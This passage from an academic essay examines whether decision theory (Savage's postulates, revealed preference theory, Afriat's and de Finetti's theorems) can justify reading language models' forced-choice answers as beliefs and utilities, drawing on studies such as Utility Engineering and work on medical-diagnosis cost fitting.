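Savage derives probabilities from bets. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than if her bus is late, she treats rain as more probable. P1 ensures that such choices rank all events, and P4 ensures that the ranking does not change with the prize. P2 ensures that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison never reverses it, provided the added event overlaps with neither side. These postulates rank events by probability but do not yet assign them numbers.

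The numerical probabilities come from P6, which guarantees events fine enough to measure any other event. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times, and she is indifferent about which sequence of heads and tails to bet on. There are 1,024 sequences, so each must have probability 1/1,024 for her. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.600. More tosses would narrow the interval, and only one number fits all the comparisons.

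Utilities come next. Savage shows that two acts are equally good for her if they give the same consequences with the same probabilities, so she can treat an act as a gamble. Assign a utility of 1 to the park flat and 0 to the flat by the motorway. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the station flat for certain and an act that gives her the park flat if an event of probability 0.7 occurs and the motorway flat if it doesn't. The station flat then has a utility of 0.7. If an act f has the consequence f_i in event E_i, its expected utility is

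$$U(f) = \sum_i P(E_i)\,u(f_i)$$

and she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the numbers assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no preference, but any other change would. The ratio of two differences between utilities is therefore the same on every permitted scale. Moving from the motorway flat to the station flat is worth 0.7 and moving from there to the park flat is worth 0.3, so the first improvement is always more than twice as large as the second.

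John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler theorem in 1944, in which the probabilities are given. Their chooser compares lotteries such as a 70% chance of the park flat and a 30% chance of the motorway flat. If her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses her preference between them, she maximises expected utility on a scale that is unique in the same sense as Savage's. This theorem covers the second half of Savage's argument, but it assumes that she accepts 70% as the chance of getting the park flat, and it can't be used to infer how likely she thinks rain is. Savage's theorem requires many more preferences but also yields her beliefs.

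### What forced-choice questions leave out

Most of the prompts in *Utility Engineering* compare outcomes, whereas Savage's postulates are about acts. The outcomes are also closer to events than to consequences in his sense, because something like a 10% fall in global poverty could happen in many ways, some much better than others. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory fits the prompts better because it defines preferences over propositions like these. But in his theory, the same preferences are usually compatible with more than one set of probabilities.

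The answer format imposes completeness. Savage's test for preference is also a forced choice, since he asks what the person would decide if only two acts were available. He considers the test inadequate because she might be indifferent, so he suggests adding a small bonus to one act to see whether she then chooses it. He accepts that this assumes we already know what she would count as a bonus, but he likes introspection even less. He also considers letting some acts be incomparable but guesses that this would be unproductive, a guess that later theorists have tested.

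The range of comparisons is much too small for Savage's theorem. With 500 outcomes and two states there are 250,000 possible acts, and with ten states there are about 10²⁷. The theorem requires preferences among all possible acts, and it requires infinitely many states. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite set of options. No finite set of answers could confirm or refute P6, Savage's continuity axiom.

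Many of these acts are also impossible. Savage defines preferences between consequences using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One outcome put to the models is an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the corresponding constant act would produce that devastation even in states where no asteroid comes near us. Asking a model to compare that act with another would mean asking about something impossible, and it is not clear what the answer would show.

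Forced-choice studies also rarely measure beliefs. If the model prefers receiving shares in a company to receiving $10,000, it may value money in the usual way and expect the shares to rise, or it may expect them to fall and value owning them for some other reason. Using Savage's theorem to separate these explanations would require many bets that researchers have not offered, and some ambiguity would remain even then.

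### Rain and the value of money

Suppose a street trader thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2. Money is worth twice as much to her if it rains, because she will have sold nothing. A second person thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, and money is worth the same to him in any weather. To find the value of a bet to either person, we multiply the prize by the probability of winning and by what each pound is worth to that person if the bet wins.

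| Bet | Trader: rain 1/2, money worth double in rain | Second person: rain 2/3, money worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| £20 if it rains | 20 | 13.3 |
| £30 if it stays dry | 15 | 10 |
| £45 if it stays dry | 22.5 | 15 |

The trader's figure for any bet on the weather is one and a half times the second person's, so the two always make the same choices. Both would choose £20 on rain over £30 on dry weather, and £45 on dry weather over either. Both satisfy Savage's postulates, since each prefers more money to less in any weather. The theorem assigns both of them a 2/3 probability of rain, although the trader believes it is 1/2.

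The theorem gives a unique probability only because it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. P3 does not guarantee this, because it requires consequences to have the same order in every state but does not require the differences in their utilities to be the same size. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes this point and concludes that infinitely many probability measures fit the same preferences, because we can multiply the utilities in one state by any positive number and compensate by changing the probabilities. On this view, no choice between acts can test whether Savage's probabilities are what the person believes. *Savage's Subjective Expected Utility Model* (Karni 2018) also criticizes treating these probabilities as beliefs.

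Savage's reply about the tennis racket suggests describing the consequences more fully, so that the trader's prizes become "£20 after a day with no sales" and "£20 after a good day". These descriptions make it more reasonable to assume constant utility, but they also make the constant acts impossible. The theorem would require an act that gives her "£20 after a day with no sales" on a day when sales were good.

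The same ambiguity arises with a language model. Suppose a model is indifferent between securing $10 million for vaccine research if there is a pandemic next year and securing $20 million if there is not. It may assign a pandemic a probability of 2/3 and value each dollar equally in both cases. Or it may assign a probability of 1/2 and value each dollar twice as much in a pandemic, which would be reasonable. The two explanations make different predictions if the model then accepts that the probability is only 1/10. The sum available in a pandemic would have to be nine times the other sum to make the model indifferent under the first explanation, but only 4.5 times under the second.

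Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use this kind of evidence. They recover both probability and utility from how someone's preferences change when she receives new information about how likely the states are. A later note with the same title (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries in which chance determines the state as well as the prize. Suppose we ask the trader and the second person to compare two such lotteries, both with a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of dry weather. One pays £10 if it rains and the other pays £20 if it stays dry. The trader is indifferent, but the second person prefers the £20 lottery. We now know what money is worth to each of them in each state, and can work out their beliefs from their ordinary bets.

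Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed a similar approach in 1983, using preferences that depend on hypothetical probabilities. Jacques Drèze studied cases where the chooser can influence which state occurs. All these approaches need evidence beyond ordinary choices between acts. Nobody can let the trader choose the chance of rain, so her answers about hypothetical weather are stated preferences. Such questions are easy to put to a language model, but its answers are stated preferences too.

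### Lotteries put to language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested one consequence of expected utility theory. They wrote lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, had models compare them with other options, and fitted a utility to each lottery with the Thurstonian method. They then compared that utility with the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by the stated probabilities. The mean difference was smaller for larger models.

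The result is informative because the fitting procedure does not force a lottery to fall at the average. A cautious model might have placed every lottery well below it. If the lotteries do fall near the average, that is some reason to think that distances between the fitted utilities measure strength of preference as well as reliability. This evidence is weaker when the two outcomes have similar utilities. If the utilities are 0.4 and 0.6, for example, any model that places the lottery between them will be within 0.1 of the average. A demanding test would need lotteries between outcomes with widely separated utilities, offered at several probabilities.

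Because the prompt states the probabilities, this is also a test of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and reveals nothing about the model's own beliefs. A model might simply have learned to calculate averages, so Mazeika and colleagues used implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events without stated probabilities. In their example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The error again fell with scale, and its correlation with scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU was −0.68.

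Implicit lotteries are closer to what Savage had in mind, but the average depends on each candidate's probability of winning. Suppose there are only two candidates, with utilities of 1 and −0.5 (invented figures). If the first has a 60% chance of winning, the average is 0.4. If the chance is 30%, it is −0.05. A match is evidence of expected utility only if the calculation uses the probabilities the model's choices rely on. Often the probabilities will barely affect the match, because a model may rate all the candidates of one party similarly, and then any probabilities give nearly the same average. A model that reacted mainly to the word "Democrat" would produce this pattern without weighing any probabilities. The lottery tests therefore support the view that larger models value uncertain prospects in an orderly way, but they do not recover beliefs and utilities separately.

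### Measuring beliefs separately

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities and then infer its utilities from its decisions. Given some information about a patient, the model may diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask for the probability that the patient has the disease. The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, the last at both high and minimal reasoning settings. They call the results revealed preferences, but these are stated preferences because the model faces no consequences if it misdiagnoses a patient in a prompt.

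Yamin and colleagues assume that the model acts as if it assigned separate losses to a false positive, a false negative and deferring. Suppose these losses are 1, 5 and 0.5, and the probability of disease is 20%. Diagnosing the disease has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and deferring has a loss of 0.5, so the model should defer. At a probability of 5%, ruling it out has an expected loss of only 0.25 and becomes the best choice. They find the losses that best explain the decisions, using a multinomial logit model in which actions with lower expected loss are more likely but not certain. Only the ratios between the losses have meaning.

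They then calculated how often the model took the action with the lowest expected cost, using both the costs the model reported when asked and the costs they had fitted to its decisions. They also repeated the diagnoses with a probability added to the prompt and fitted new costs each time. The probability was either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference value calculated from patient data or clinicians' models.

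| Model | Costs the model reports | Fitted costs, no probability in prompt | Fitted costs, own estimate in prompt | Fitted costs, reference probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

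The models describe their own priorities badly. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they then scored, but 24% is still a poor score. In some tasks the models almost always deferred, and any set of costs will explain that if the cost of deferring is low enough. In those tasks, we learn very little from a high score for the fitted costs about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

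Asking for probabilities addresses the problem of the street trader, provided the model acts on the probabilities it reports. Suppose a model switches from "no disease" to "disease" when it reports a 20% chance of disease. The expected costs of the two errors are equal at that point, so a false negative must cost four times as much as a false positive. If the model acts on a probability of one third when it reports 20%, the ratio is only two. Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of imprecise reports. Random errors averaging about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports of each probability changed the ratios by less than 2%. Neither check would detect a model that consistently reports lower probabilities than it acts on.

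Some evidence bears on whether the reported probabilities guide decisions. Yamin and colleagues say that the wording of their main question performed well when they tested this in earlier work. Andrews describes the same work as finding violations, and takes it to suggest that the probabilities models report are not a fully coherent basis for their decisions. Both descriptions can be true if even the best wording gives imperfect results.

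The most important finding for Savage's theory is that adding a probability to the prompt can change a model's fitted costs. In his framework, information about how likely a disease is should change a person's probabilities and leave her utilities alone. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate, which contained no new information about the patient, the models deferred less and the fitted costs changed considerably. Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if they gave it the reference probability. Predictions that kept the original costs failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.75 with costs fitted to the new decisions, but those costs already contained information about the decisions being predicted.

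This weakens the case for a single underlying utility function, at least in these tasks. The fitted costs summarise how a model decides under one version of the prompt, and under some versions the summary is very accurate. But they do not seem to be a stable set of priorities that the model combines with whatever probabilities it has. The same evidence also makes it harder to apply Karni and Schmeidler's approach to language models, because that approach depends on new information changing only beliefs.

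Yamin and colleagues had more success when they specified costs in the prompt and asked the model to use them. They predicted the improvement if the model fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56, compared with 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions. So models usually moved towards the stated costs, but often only part of the way, and sometimes they moved away from them. A developer can therefore influence a model's trade-offs by stating them, but cannot assume that the model has adopted them.

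### Tests for a finite set of choices

Some representation theorems need only finitely many preferences. Andrews proposes using three such theorems to evaluate language models and to regularise them by adding a training penalty for inconsistency. Each theorem gives a condition that a finite set of answers satisfies if and only if some probability, some utility function or some combination of the two could account for them. Andrews does not test the proposal on any models.

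The first theorem, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns only probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If it treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay £1, it will pay £1.10 for the pair and receive £1 whether or not it rains. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids such guaranteed losses exactly when it obeys the laws of probability. Andrews would set the penalty at the largest guaranteed loss per pound staked, 5p in this example.

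Afriat's theorem does the same for purchases. Suppose a shopper with £10 buys two apples and four pears when apples cost £1 and pears £2. When the prices are reversed, she buys four apples and two pears. On each occasion the other basket would have cost only £8, so each basket appears better than the other. This violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which forbids such cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat proved that choices from a finite set of budgets satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all. An efficiency index measures how far choices depart from the axiom. The shopper's index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost more than 80% of what she spent.

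Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews thinks richer choices would be more demanding. A high score is also compatible with having no preferences about the goods. For example, a program might always spend half its budget on each good only because halving is easy. It would still score a perfect 1, because an equal split maximizes some utility function.

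The third theorem, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, is a finite counterpart to Savage's. The chooser divides a budget between claims that pay out in different states, such as £1 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry. Suppose she buys more rain claims than dry ones when rain claims cost 60p and dry ones 40p, and more dry claims than rain ones when the prices are reversed. If she is averse to risk, the first choice makes sense only if she thinks rain at least one and a half times as likely as dry weather, and the second only if she thinks dry weather at least one and a half times as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both. Echenique and Saito's condition rules out all such conflicts, and it holds exactly when some probability and some risk-averse utility function explain every choice.

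This kind of test would detect incoherence between a model's beliefs and its utilities that the other two tests would miss. Andrews found no published example of anyone applying it to language models. The test could not distinguish the street trader from the second person, because both would buy the same claims at any prices. A model that passed might also have any of many utility functions, since a finite set of choices does not determine a unique one. Andrews stresses that any of these functions might be terrible for a model to have.

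The tests also depend on a view about what rationality requires. Some models prefer gambles with known probabilities to gambles with unknown ones. Andrews notes that this conflicts with Savage's theory but might be desirable in a system facing real uncertainty. He suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it is not clear that different roles should have the same beliefs, though different wordings of the same problem should receive consistent answers. A model tested this way could satisfy every condition in each role and still have a different utility function in each.

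Using the tests in training would change what a pass means. If an untrained chooser satisfies Afriat's condition across many varied budgets, one explanation is that it has preferences and acts on them. If developers have penalised a model for violating the condition, the penalty explains why its choices are consistent, whichever utility function the model ended up with.

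## Whether choice reveals preference

All the methods described so far rely on the same argument. If a tenant rents the flat by the park when the flat by the station was also available, and people choose what they prefer, then she prefers the park flat or is indifferent between the two. Critics have attacked both premises, because people can be wrong about which options they have and do not always choose what they prefer. Defenders mostly reply that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, which saves the argument but weakens its conclusion.

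### Samuelson's condition

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without psychology. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that goods give people. By the 1930s many theorists relied only on the order of utilities, not their size, but Samuelson thought that even this kept traces of something nobody could observe. He wanted a theory that used only prices, incomes and purchases.

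His main assumption was that if a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she never buys y when she could afford x. Suppose she buys x at prices p and a different basket y at prices p′, and write p·y for the cost of y at prices p. The condition is then

$$p \cdot y \le p \cdot x \;\Rightarrow\; p' \cdot x > p' \cdot y$$

The shopper in the previous section who swapped her quantities of apples and pears violates it, because each time she could have bought the other basket for less.

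The condition yields predictions without any claim about the shopper's thoughts or feelings. Suppose the price of pears rises, and someone gives her just enough extra money to keep buying her old basket x. She instead buys y, which costs the same as x at the new prices. Since she could have bought x, the condition implies that y would have cost more than x at the old prices. Only the price of pears has changed, so y must have become cheaper relative to x because it contains fewer pears.

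The phrase "revealed preference", which Samuelson used in the title of a 1948 paper, can refer either to what someone is disposed to choose or to the outcome they want. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates the difference with a man who joins a riot against the government. He reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It does not follow that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a language model that prints "A" reveals that it was disposed to print "A" rather than "B". Researchers who conclude that it prefers the outcome labelled A are making a further claim, which does not follow from the choice alone.

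### Manners and commitments

In a 1973 paper, the economist Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show how a moral rule can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose they stay silent because they follow a rule against betraying people. An observer would infer that each prefers the result of staying silent, although each may want above all to leave prison as early as possible.

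Sen returned to the subject in 1977 with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair, since he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. This doesn't answer the complaint, since the first boy would have taken the small apple only to be polite. Sen calls this commitment, which means choosing something you expect to be worse for you than an available alternative. He distinguishes it from sympathy, in which another person's happiness affects your own. A boy who enjoyed watching his friend eat the large apple might be happier with the small one.

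Whether choice reveals preference depends on what a preference includes. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists use the word for a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. On that definition, a boy who takes the small apple out of politeness does prefer to take it, so his choice reveals his preference. But we can't infer from it which apple he would enjoy more, or which he would like someone else to give him.

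In a 1993 paper, Sen describes a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but who would have taken an apple if there had been two. No fixed ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" explains both choices. Savage's remedy for the tennis racket, redescribing the options, works here too, because taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. But if researchers may redescribe the options whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices will count as inconsistent. Sen concluded that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without some idea of what the person is trying to do.

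In another of his examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine you would go home, because you would have learned something about him from the offer. This complicates Buchanan and Foster's test of independence, which counts any effect of adding a plainly worse portfolio as a failure. That will usually be right, but a bad option might also change what a model infers about the question. For example, the model might infer that the question is a test of attention.

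### Choosing under a false belief

Even someone who always chooses what she prefers can choose only among the options she thinks she has. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. To infer either a person's preferences or his beliefs from his choices, we therefore need to know the other.

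People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter may want a certain candidate to win, but she chooses only how to vote. Hausman argues that if preferences covered only the objects of choice, her past votes would not help us predict her vote between two new candidates. They do help, because they are evidence of the policies and personalities she favours. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers cannot bring about or prevent many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as an asteroid heading towards the Earth.

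### Any goal fits any behaviour

Even if we know what someone believes, we cannot infer what she wants from her choices without knowing what mistakes she makes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who can predict everything an agent will do and wants to work out the agent's goals. They represent what the agent wants with a reward function R, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. They represent how well or badly the agent pursues its goals with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π that specifies what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

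Any reward function can perfectly fit any policy if it is paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. More observations would not help the observer choose between reward functions, because this holds even when the observer already knows the whole policy.

Preferring simpler explanations does not settle what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose an agent always picks whichever of two outcomes saves more lives. One very simple explanation is that it wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, and does so without error. A third is that it wants to avoid exactly those actions and is as bad as possible at getting what it wants. Each of these programs consists of the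 policy and a few extra lines. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no rival can be much shorter.

Simplicity cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Take the true explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and suppose that the agent treats every reward function as the true planner would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out:

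$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed explanation needs only slightly more code, so an agent that tries to save lives and one that tries to lose them but always fails are about equally simple to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the three simple ones, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it operates. The results about length assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that encodes the right answer as a single character.

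The statistical models in earlier sections avoid the problem by assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the formula that AI researchers most often use for human choices. This is the softmax formula with expected utilities in place of token scores and, in place of 1/T, a factor β that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the answers cannot show that β is positive. Researchers assume that it is, which is sensible. The formula also treats mistakes as random, but the paper points out that human mistakes are often systematic. For example, a tenant who always underestimates how long a journey will take will look like someone who enjoys commuting.

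According to Armstrong and Mindermann, shared assumptions about how people think lead us to reject the idea that people try to get the worst of everything. We cannot derive these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone. Without them, a machine acting on its guess about someone's goals could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the greatest loss any policy could cause. It is less clear which assumptions we should make about a language model. We would not believe that a person wanted nothing and just followed a rule, but that explanation is quite plausible for a program that developers have trained to produce certain answers.

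### Preference as a pattern in choices

In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they call "mindless economics". They argue that economic models make claims about choices, not about minds or brains, so they don't count it as an objection to a utility function that predicts what people buy that nobody calculates utilities while shopping.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) offers a more qualified defence. She accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. If Tony thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, he is choosing among the other restaurants, and his choice reveals a preference among those. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent are then no longer making the same choice, so we cannot observe what they chose by seeing where they eat. He adds that most preferences would have to be hypothetical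 choices, which are really predictions. In his view, a disposition to choose toast if one believed it was available is already a mental state.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives two further reasons for leaving psychology out. First, she observes that people choose from habit, impulse, obligation or careful thought, and that decision theory can describe all of these choices as long as they are consistent. Researchers have also applied it successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. Second, she argues that the theory needs preferences between very specific options, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one is not late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. People want coffee but seldom have attitudes to anything so detailed. Hausman replies that people do not choose between such detailed options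 either, so both interpretations have to idealise.

Critics also object that "she chose tea because she prefers tea" explains nothing if preferring tea just means choosing it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can bring many separate choices under one pattern without identifying their cause. This seems right for someone whose purchases over a year fit a single utility function, though such an explanation gives us no reason to expect the pattern to continue if the cause of her choices changes.

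Treating preferences as patterns of choice is attractive for language models because there is so little agreement about the models' psychology. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, but he restricts his own account to human beings. If preferences are patterns of choice, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o are its preferences if they predict its choices. But researchers who define preferences this way need a further argument to claim that satisfying them would be good for GPT-4o. They also need to describe the options as the model registers them, and in a forced-choice question the model may register only a choice between two letters to print.

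### What a utility function says about a mind

Philosophers remain divided over revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists Sen, Hausman, Guala, Franz Dietrich and Christian List among the theory's opponents, and Vredenburgh and Thoma among its recent defenders. Dietrich and List are mentalists, who regard preferences as real states of mind that help to produce choices. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists infer from observable effects but do not equate with those effects. Choices may likewise be our main evidence for preferences without being the preferences themselves. The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks mentalism is better for describing people, but that we need the behavioural interpretation when we use decision theory to say how they ought to choose. Researchers who want to know what a language model values are describing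 it, so by Okasha's division they need mentalism.

A mentalist needs more than a theorem like Savage's, which proves that we can represent certain preferences as maximising expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that, unless we assume expected utility theory from the start, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. For example, suppose we replace every probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. Someone who gave rain a probability of 0.6 then has a belief of 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in dry weather, which add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. If she multiplies the utility of each prize by b − 1, the weights are 5.4 and 3.6, which have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.4, so she makes the same choices as before. Savage's theorem does not establish whether her beliefs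 are different or are the same beliefs on another scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because that depends on what beliefs are.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object more generally that representing a bank machine as a human teller who never tires does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing how he is disposed to act. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes a certain plan would do so, but he keeps protecting her. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants.

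Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem alone doesn't rule out such a complete mismatch between someone's desires and actions. Ruling it out takes a further assumption, which has to be either an empirical claim or a definition. The evidence counts against it as an empirical claim about people. Many people would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, and other theories, such as prospect theory, predict human choices better than expected utility theory does. If the assumption is a definition, evidence can't refute it, but "utility" then means whatever number the theorem assigns, and we still need a reason to connect that number with desire.

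The same dilemma applies to claims about language models. Researchers can define a model's values as the utilities that best fit its answers, but then they cannot cite the fit as evidence that the model has values in the ordinary sense. If they mean values in the ordinary sense, they need to show why these utilities describe the model better than alternatives such as the mixtures of orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

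### Ten thousand dollars or a car

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $10,000 and a car, it chose the money regardless of which option came first. If the money is option A and the model answers "A", it may prefer the money, but each of the objections to revealed preference suggests another explanation.

GPT-4o may only be following the instruction to answer. This is a little like what Sen calls commitment, although it is not clear that GPT-4o has any welfare to set aside. The instruction explains why the model returned a letter instead of writing that it has no use for either option, but not why it chose the money whichever letter labelled it. The instruction explains the model's answer much better when the sum is 3,000 dollars, because position bias decided the answer there.

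GPT-4o cannot drive or hold a bank account, but it may answer as a character who can, like the people in the text it learned from. Its choice would then reveal something about that character. Researchers could change the character and repeat the question, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as different politicians. A choice that changes easily with the character is poor evidence of a preference the model has in every role. If the choice stays the same across a wide range of roles, the distinction between the model and the character matters less.

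A related possibility is that the model is predicting a typical reply. Developers first train language models to predict text, so if most people would take the money, that answer would be a good prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies directly here, because the answer fits a model that wants money, one that wants to match what people say, and one that wants nothing and has learned a rule. Researchers could ask GPT-4o in a separate conversation what most people would choose. If its answers matched across many questions, they would have little reason to attribute a further preference to the model. Consistent differences would be evidence against simple imitation, though the model might still be predicting what a good assistant would say.

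Alternatively, GPT-4o may have misread the option. A new car usually costs far more than 10,000 dollars, and the owner could sell it, so someone who wanted as much money as possible would take the new car. GPT-4o may have assumed an old one, failed to consider selling it, or cared less about cars than their price would suggest. As with Tony's mistake about the restaurant, a belief about the car and a preference for money lead to the same answer. Stating the car's market value and whether the owner may sell it would remove much of the ambiguity.

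### When a model would have a preference

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have beliefs and desires according to two philosophical accounts. Interpretationists think a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing goals to it. On this view, its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Representationalists think a system must have internal states that represent the world and affect its behaviour in the right way.

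An interpretationist would not learn much from GPT-4o's choice of 10,000 dollars, because printing "A" promotes the goal of getting money only if the model believes somebody will pay it for doing so. It more plausibly treats the prompt as a question to answer, in which case printing a letter promotes the goal of following instructions or satisfying the user. Wang and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence, because the model has to do the task it chooses. Even so, an interpretationist would want to see the same goal in other behaviour. If GPT-4o wanted money, it should negotiate for payment when given the chance, and accept a less pleasant task to earn more.

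A system that mostly produces text can behave this way. Goldstein and Levinstein note that people do a great deal through text alone, and that AI agents can now carry out long programming tasks by making a plan, running tests and revising the plan when it fails. But the user sets the goal, current agents usually start each session without memories of the last, and their training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does.

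They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it does not always say what it believes. Either reply could defend the idea that models have preferences, but neither helps much in interpreting fitted utilities. If each conversation is a separate agent, a utility function fitted to thousands of conversations describes a population of agents and possibly no single agent in it. If the model is trying to please the user, the utilities describe what it expects users to like.

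A representationalist would look for an internal state behind the choice of money. The linear probes in *Utility Engineering* are a start, and researchers could next alter the activations the probes read to see whether the choice changes. A change would show that the state affects the answer, but the model might still be using it to predict what most people would choose. To test for that, researchers could check whether the state has the same effect when they ask GPT-4o what a stranger would prefer, and whether it affects what the model does when it can actually earn money.

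Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have desires. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, who look for desires in a system's internal states, because we can examine everything inside a language model but have much less behaviour to go on than we do with people. Only OpenAI can examine GPT-4o this way, because it has not released the model's weights. Other researchers would have to use an open model and could not assume that GPT-4o works the same way.

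## Whether measured preferences hold outside the question

Suppose a tenant says she would rather live by the park than by the station. If she has that preference, she should give the same answer to a rephrased question. Her answer should also help predict what else she does, such as which viewings she books. And if the park flat will go to whoever returns the paperwork first, she should return it quickly. Someone who always repeats an opinion but never acts on it would pass only the first of these tests. Researchers have run versions of all three on language models. The models do well when only the wording changes and poorly when a preferred outcome depends on how hard they work.

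### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after changing features of the question that should not matter. They translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, added typing errors and stray capitals, asked which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer", and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. Each time, the new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones, whereas randomly generated utilities did not. The utilities of seven outcomes they tracked hardly changed as they added more of the software material.

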